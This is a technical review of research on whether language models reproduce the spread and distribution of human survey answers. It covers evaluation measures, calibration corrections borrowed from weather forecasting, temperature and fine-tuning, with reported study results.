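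A model whose responses vary less than people's can make an effect easier to detect. Suppose people order 55 units on average under one payment scheme and 60 under another, with a standard deviation of 20. With 100 people in each group, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a model with the same averages and group sizes but a standard deviation of 5, the difference is 7.1 standard errors. Matching the direction and significance of human results is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the right variance, and too little variance can make a small effect look large.

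Simulations can also show effects that don't appear in human data. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested seven proposed chains of influence, in which one attitude affects a second, which affects an outcome. The human data showed no clear sign of any of them, but the simulated answers supported some. The study also used each model's simulated employees to build a formula for predicting performance from attitudes. For 20 of the 37 models, the formula predicted real employees' performance less accurately than guessing the average.

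Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of patterns in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. They compared data from 15 models with seven social surveys, four of which followed the same people over time. They checked the distribution of each variable, the relationships between variables, and the order of life events. For each pattern, they repeatedly tested whether the real and simulated statistics differed, then reported how often the test found no significant difference.

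The models had clear limitations when the prompts contained little information about each person. Training on social science data appeared to help, though the evidence was preliminary. A large error can go undetected in a small sample, so pass rates from such tests are not comparable across studies with different numbers of people.

### What a failed comparison implies

Researchers disagree about how much these failures matter. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that results so far have been limited but argue that the remaining challenges can be addressed, for instance by giving models more context or fine-tuning them on social science data. BehaviorBench's fine-tuning result supports this view for familiar tasks. *Probable but Not Valid* also cites a study in which language models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters.

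*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common but riskier approach, "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting, then use it in place of people in a related one. For example, some have argued that a model that reproduces the main results of trust games can be used to study human trust in general. The large differences between scores on SimBench's datasets count against this approach. Claude's scores on two sets of moral dilemmas, for instance, were more than 100 points apart.

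Agreement on averages is an especially weak basis for such a step. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) points out that such agreement doesn't show that a simulation preserves individual answers, relationships within subgroups or scientific conclusions. The average may also be right by accident. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) notes that errors in the makeup of a simulated population can cancel errors in how its groups answer. For instance, if young people support a policy more than others do, a simulation with too many young people could still get average support right by underestimating their support.

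D'Ecclesiis and colleagues propose testing a simulation for its intended use. Filling in a missing answer requires accurate predictions of individuals, estimating the spread of opinion requires the right distribution, and comparing groups requires the right differences between them. They tried this on a 2024 European Union survey about artificial intelligence. Four language models answered as each respondent, using a detailed profile. The table shows their results for general attitudes to AI, on a scale from 1 to 4, alongside those of a random forest, a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' answers.

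| Model | Average squared error | Standard deviation ratio | Wasserstein distance | Size of education differences (people = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.246 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.292 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.335 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.364 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.627 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 3.36 |

The random forest predicted individuals best, GPT-4.1 mini came closest to the overall distribution, and Claude most accurately estimated the size of the differences between education groups. All four language models put the education groups in nearly the right order. A researcher who only wanted to know which group is most favorable to AI could use any of them, but Grok made the differences more than three times too large.

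The same models did much worse on questions about specific uses of AI at work, such as monitoring employees. All four overstated how negative people were, by 0.26 to 0.69 points. The respondents and profiles came from the same survey, so success on one topic is poor evidence of success on a related one.

Testing a simulation for the properties its intended use requires is sensible, because some failures don't matter for a particular purpose. It also keeps researchers from rejecting a faithful simulation because it predicts individuals poorly. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues report that Xie and colleagues likewise oppose making individual prediction the main standard for population data. But the rule works only if researchers choose the required properties before they see the results. Many uses also depend on more properties than they seem to. Researchers studying group differences, for example,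 need the right variance within groups to judge whether a difference is large.

### Which measures researchers use

Most of these comparisons measure distances between pooled distributions.

| Study | Main measures of the distribution |
|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Total variation distance |
| Huang and colleagues | Wasserstein distance, standard deviation ratio |
| Zhang and colleagues | Wasserstein distance |
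| Xie and colleagues | Share of significance tests passed |
| D'Ecclesiis and colleagues | Standard deviation ratio, Wasserstein and Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances, errors at selected percentiles |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Averages, variance, regression coefficients |

None of these is a rank histogram or a comparison of spread with error. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also summarize how 13 earlier studies, including those by Bisbee and Xie, checked their simulations, and the summaries mention no rank histograms. Researchers have used other forecasting tools to study language models, such as the reliability diagrams for income predictions and the CRPS for stories described earlier. Rank histograms and spread-to-error ratios still appear to be rare in studies of simulated populations.

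One reason may be that surveys have many answers to each question, so researchers can measure distances directly. But a detailed profile usually matches only one real person, and the forecasting tools are designed for that situation. The standard deviation ratio is a poor substitute because it mixes variation within profiles with differences between them.

The European results allow a rough check of spread against error. If the model's answer and the person's answer are independent once the profile is known, then:

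average squared error = people's variance within profiles + model's variance within profiles + average squared error in the model's profile averages

The random forest's squared error, 0.246, is a reasonable estimate of people's variance within profiles. If so, GPT-4.1 mini's error of 0.364 means its own variance within profiles is at most 0.118, less than half the human figure. Claude's is at most 0.046, less than a fifth of the human figure. A faithful simulator would have an error of about 0.49, higher than the errors of three of the four language models.

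GPT-4.1 mini's answers therefore vary far too little among people with the same profile, but exaggerated differences between profiles partly make up for this and bring the overall standard deviation ratio to 0.85. This estimate depends on how much of the variation in people's answers the profiles can explain. The random forest explained about 27 percent of the variance, and profiles would have to explain nearly half for GPT-4.1 mini to have enough variation within profiles. Generating several answers per profile would measure that variation directly.

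## Correcting a model's distribution and testing it again

Raw weather ensembles usually have a systematic bias and too little spread, so forecasters correct them before issuing a forecast. They fit the correction using past ensembles and the weather that followed each one, then test it on later cases. Researchers can correct a model of human behavior the same way, with a sample of human answers in place of the weather record.

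### How forecasters correct an ensemble

*Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) describes two common methods. Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces a temperature ensemble with a bell curve. In its simplest form, it sets

corrected mean = a + b × ensemble mean

corrected variance = c + d × ensemble variance

Forecasters choose the four numbers that give the best average score, often the CRPS, on past cases. The number a removes a constant bias, b stretches or shrinks the differences between days, and c and d adjust the spread. The other method, Bayesian model averaging, places a curve around each member and gives more weight to members that did well in the past. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (Baran, Horányi and Nemoda, 2013) applied both methods to Hungarian forecasts of temperature and wind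 speed. Both improved calibration and made single-value forecasts more accurate.

Quantile mapping replaces each of the model's values with the value at the same percentile of the observed record, without assuming a bell curve. Fitted to the five-answer question, it would turn the narrow model's 2s into 1s and its 4s into 5s, and would change half of its 3s into 2s or 4s. The corrected distribution would match people's exactly, but so would almost any model's, because the map reproduces the answers that the researcher fitted it to, so the researcher can only tell whether the correction works by testing it on new cases.

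Quantile mapping also doesn't use information about which forecast belongs to which outcome. It would leave the sign-biased forecaster unchanged, since that forecaster's pooled distribution is already right. EMOS is fitted to pairs of forecasts and outcomes, so it would estimate b = −1 and fully correct the forecaster.

### Why one temperature is not enough

The simplest correction for a language model is to change its temperature, which can work very well. For example, one version of the narrow model gives the five answers 1, 10, 78, 10 and 1 percent of the time. Raising its temperature to 3 brings every share within 1 percentage point of the human share.

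If the peak is moved so that the model gives answers 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1, 1, 10, 78 and 10 percent, answer 4 remains the most common at every temperature. Raising the temperature to 3 reduces the total variation distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.58 to 0.31. The distance approaches 0.20 only when the temperature is so high that the model chooses almost equally among the five answers.

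A single temperature also applies to every question. If people split 95–5 on another question and the model already matches them, a temperature of 3 changes its split to 73–27. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) points out that raising the temperature tends to pull the average on an ordered scale toward the center, which can make a correct average wrong. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) found that raising the temperature above each model's default moved correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones in all three models tested.

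*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) measured how much adjusting temperature can correct a model's distribution. The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and 1,506 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

| Correction | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
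| Fine-tuning, tested on new questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires the human answers to that question, so the method can't be used on questions people haven't answered yet. It shows how much adjusting temperature could help at most, and fine-tuning came close to that limit without seeing those answers.

### Corrections outside the model

Kambhatla and colleagues corrected the models' percentages with a regression, without changing the models themselves. For each answer in a distribution, they paired the model's percentage with the human one. They fitted the regression to predict the human percentage from the model's, then rescaled the predictions for each distribution to total 100 percent.

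Unlike temperature, a regression that uses only the model's percentage for each answer can give some probability to an answer that the model never chose. But it can't correct two answers differently if the model gave them the same percentage. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers 20 percent each, while people give them 50 and 10 percent.

The researchers tested the correction with 15 models and three surveys, on questions they had not used to fit the regression. The match improved in 94.8 percent of settings, and the average gain was 16.3 points on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The correction helped most where the models had done worst. For five leading models told which group to imitate, the average score rose from 64 to 85 with repeated sampling and from 81 to 86 with verbalized distributions. For some demographic groups, the correction made the match worse.

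Part of this gain may have little to do with the language models. On World Values Survey questions with no group in the prompt, 9 of the 15 corrected results, from four different models, had the same score of 80.3. The regression had probably learned to ignore its input and give every answer the same share, which would make their corrected predictions the same as the uniform model's. The test sets were also small. One survey contributed 14 questions, and only a tenth of them were used for testing, so its results depend on one or two questions.

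Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, also kept the language model frozen but sampled many answers from it. They used a small neural network to predict the average human answer from 50 GPT-4o answers, each for a different persona, and a numerical representation of the question's text. On three datasets, the network's error was 44 to 58 percent lower than the error from using GPT-4o's average answer. Using all 50 answers worked better than using only their mean, so the spread of a model's answers contains useful information even when that spread is wrong.

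To predict individuals, the network received facts about the person and answers from eight language models. On a dataset of school mathematics questions, it reduced the error by 71 percent. A version without the language models' answers reduced the error by 70 percent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the human training data.

The network learns by minimizing squared error, which is lowest when it predicts each person's average answer, so its predictions should vary less than people's answers do. On four questions with seven-point scales, the Wasserstein distance fell by only 4 to 19 percent compared with using the mean of the sampled answers.

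### The collision ratio

Fine-tuning on human answers changes the model itself. Skobelev, Fithian and Han, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested whether it brings a model's diversity to the human level. They measured diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

C(p) = Σ p_k²

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. In the five-answer example, two people give the same answer with probability 0.26, and two answers from the narrow model match with probability 0.66, so the ratio is 2.54. The model's answers are too concentrated if the ratio is above 1 and too diverse if it is below 1. For texts that are rarely identical, the average similarity of two texts, scored from 0 to 1, can replace the probability of an exact match.

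To see which way an error will go, imagine fitting the same model many times, each time on a new sample of human answers. Let b_k be the difference between the average fitted probability of answer k and the true one. The average collision probability then exceeds the human one by

variance + Σ b_k² + 2 × Σ p_k b_k

The variance measures how much the fitted probabilities change from one sample to the next, summed over the answers. Neither the variance nor the squared bias, the middle term, can be negative. The last term, the alignment, is positive when the errors add probability to answers that are already popular and negative when they take probability away from those answers.

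| Model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.54 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0.06 | −0.12 | 0.77 |
| Copies the shares of 10 random people | 0.074 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 |

The last model has no bias, but it looks collapsed because a sample of ten people tends to be more concentrated than the population. Too little data can therefore make a model look mode-collapsed even when the training method has no flaw. Skobelev and colleagues checked the formula by training 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found errors in both directions.

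They also proved a limit on the size of the error:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model q from the human distribution p, averaged over people's answers. The proof has three steps.

1. Whether two answers match depends only on the pair, so the gap can't exceed the total variation distance between the model's distribution of pairs and people's.
2. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the divergence between the two distributions of pairs.
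3. Because the answers are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers. The 2 and the ½ cancel.

For the uniform model, the divergence is 0.139 and the limit on the gap is 0.37, while the actual gap is 0.06. The limit is usually loose, and for long texts it is normally useless because the divergence adds up over tokens. It is mainly useful because it shrinks to zero as the model approaches the human distribution. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, diversity has to approach the human level.

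### Surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned four small models on the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and one question. The table gives the median collision ratio before fine-tuning, across thousands of combinations of question and group.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
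|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

After fine-tuning on all the available data, every ratio was between 0.99 and 1.02. But fine-tuning on only a little data could make a ratio worse. For Qwen3.5 2B on the GSS, the ratio started almost perfect and rose to 2.22 before it recovered. With more than about 3,000 examples, all the median ratios stayed within 10 percent of 1.

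A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as concentrated as people's, but the model may favor different answers. For example, the model from the first section that gives the five answers 40, 20, 10, 10 and 20 percent of the time has a ratio of exactly 1, but its total variation distance from people is 0.40, as large as the narrow model's. Qwen3.5 2B, a real model, had a ratio close to 1 on all three surveys before fine-tuning, yet its median distance from people was at least 0.318 on each.

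The distances also needed more data to improve than the ratios did. Three thousand GSS examples amount to about eight answers per question, far too few to learn how each group responds. The distance kept falling as the data grew, up to 4.7 million examples on the GSS. By then the median distance was between 0.057 and 0.109 for every model and survey.

Those distances were calculated partly from the answers of people in the training data. For people left out of training, the median distance fell from 0.380–0.799 to 0.187–0.282. Some of the remaining distance must be sampling noise, since a human distribution could be based on as few as five answers. But the questions were the same in training and testing, so the experiment, like BehaviorBench's fine-tuning, shows only that models can learn how people answer familiar questions.

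The researchers repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems. They measured the similarity of two programs by counting the changes needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. Before fine-tuning, both Gemma models were less diverse than people (ratios of 1.04 and 1.64) and both Qwen models were more diverse (0.74 and 0.84). After fine-tuning, the four ratios were between 0.92 and 1.00. The comparison leaves out programs with invalid syntax, which made up 86 percent of Qwen3.5 4B's output before fine-tuning, so that model's starting ratio is uncertain.

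### Beating the training sample

A researcher with enough human answers to fine-tune a model could instead report the percentages in that sample. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore used the sample as a baseline. On five surveys, the sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135. Ordinary fine-tuning on the sample gave 0.121 with Qwen3 4B and 0.139 with Llama 3 8B, so the fine-tuned Llama was slightly less accurate than the sample alone.

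Distribution Shift Alignment trains a model in two stages. The first fits the model's answer probabilities to the percentage of people in each demographic group who gave each answer. The second is based on the assumption that changing one trait, such as living in a city instead of the countryside, shifts the answers in the same way whatever a person's other traits are. This shift is estimated by quantile mapping over all pairs of groups that differ only in that trait. The model then learns to predict a small group's answers by shifting those of a larger group.

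This reduced the distance to 0.106 with Qwen3 4B and 0.113 with Llama 3 8B. The researchers estimate that the method needs 53 to 69 percent less human data to reach the same accuracy. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning on new questions and new populations. But the gain depends on the assumption about traits. If city life affects young and old people differently, the second stage will tend to smooth away that difference.

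### Side effects

Jo also found that training a model to match the distribution of human answers on one survey topic improved the match on almost every other topic, especially related ones. Training on politics, for instance, helped with questions about trust in institutions. But the model became less accurate in most of the general knowledge test subjects shown. Its free-form answers seemed unaffected.

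A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, had the opposite side effects. Its general knowledge scores improved, but it cut off about a third of its stories early and told jokes without punchlines. The training answers were a few words long and ended with a stop marker, so the model may mostly have learned to stop early, rather than lost the ability to write. Its distribution also improved much less than the survey version's. On new questions, the average total variation distance fell from about 0.74 to 0.67.

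These results come from one very small model, and larger models may react differently. Using the fine-tuned model only for simulation and a separate model for everything else would avoid the problem.

### Training on the wrong reward and on proper scores

More data helps only if the training objective favors the human distribution. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned models on World Values Survey answers from 12 countries and tested them on six new questions. DPO raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, from 49.7 to 57.9 percent. But it also reduced the standard deviation of the model's answers from 64 to 50 percent of that of human answers. The Wasserstein distance still improved, so anyone checking only that measure would have missed the loss of spread.

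The main tests used a temperature of zero, which removes all variation between people with the same persona. But at a temperature of 1, the spread was still only 51 percent, so the model's probabilities themselves were too concentrated. Ziaei didn't repeat this check for the version trained by supervised fine-tuning, so that version's small loss of spread doesn't contradict the results of Skobelev and colleagues, who measured probabilities directly.

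Another experiment rewarded each answer according to how many people in that country gave it. The average reward is then the model's chance of agreeing with a random person there, which is highest if the model always gives the most common answer. This reward therefore doesn't teach the human distribution, and training with it reduced the spread of Qwen3.5 9B's answers from 73 to 21 percent of the human level.

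A proper scoring rule avoids this flaw. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to give probabilities for news events. They rewarded each version with a different proper scoring rule and tested all five on 965 new questions. The table includes the two most familiar rules and the one that did worst, which puts most weight on probabilities near 50 percent. ECE is expected calibration error, and lower values are better in both columns.

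| Reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Score centered on 50 percent | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Although all five rewards are proper, they produced different forecasters after the same number of training steps. The small differences may be due to chance, since the main comparison used only one training run per version.

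Each training question had a single outcome, which is encouraging for imitating people, because a model could in principle learn a population's percentages from one respondent per context. But the reward depended on a probability that the model stated, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would vary its own actions in those proportions. News events with two outcomes are also a simpler target than a survey scale.

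### How a second test can mislead

A developer who tunes a model to one measure can improve the measure without fixing the distribution. This applies to both the collision ratio and the spread-to-error ratio, so a retest should include at least one measure that was not used in the correction. Choosing the best of many corrections can also make the improvement look larger than it is. If 20 corrections are equally good and their measured distances have independent errors of 0.01, the best one will look about 0.02 better than it is. The researcher should therefore retest the chosen correction on data that was not used to choose it.

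The test data must also differ from the training data in the same way that the intended use will. New respondents are enough if the simulation will answer the same questions for more people. If it will answer new questions, the training data must exclude every version of the test questions, including reworded ones. Asking a model whether it remembers a survey isn't enough to rule out that it was trained on the survey's data. Huang and Lee asked three models ten times per question to recall the published percentages, and the models always responded that they couldn't, but the researchers note that individual survey responses could still have been in the training data.

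The safest test is to predict answers that haven't been collected yet. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, publicly registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions before the 2026 Baltimore Area Survey began. They had built 1,271 simulated residents from the previous year's respondents, using up to 258 earlier answers for each. Ten of the questions had appeared in 2024, but leaving them out gave similar results.

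The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and real rankings. For the variance of the answers, the correlation was only 0.31. Two fine-tuned versions raised it to 0.44 and 0.43, so they were better at predicting which questions people disagreed on more. But they did not match the full distribution of answers any better. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected the predicted distribution for 20 of the 22 questions before fine-tuning, and for 21 and 22 questions with the two fine-tuned versions.

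With samples this large, a gap of about 5.5 percentage points is enough for rejection, so those counts don't show how serious the errors were. Some were very large. For example, the original model predicted that 85 percent of residents walk a few times a week, but only 16 percent gave that answer.

Pooled results can hide failures too. In Ziaei's study, the fine-tuned Tulu model kept 50 percent of the human spread on average, but 87 percent for Britain and 11 percent for Nigeria. Its accuracy was higher for Nigeria than for Britain, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the lost spread. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 simulated people, although Kenyans averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Replacing 5 percent of Tulu's answers with those of an untuned model raised the overall spread from 51 to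 62 percent of the human spread on a separate test set, but Nigeria reached only 36 percent.

Testing every group and question separately can still miss errors in how one person's answers relate to each other. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) reports that generating each respondent's answers in sequence captured these relationships better than fine-tuning on single questions did. But the sequential method usually matched the distribution of answers to each question less accurately, so a developer who retested only single questions would have chosen the single-question method.
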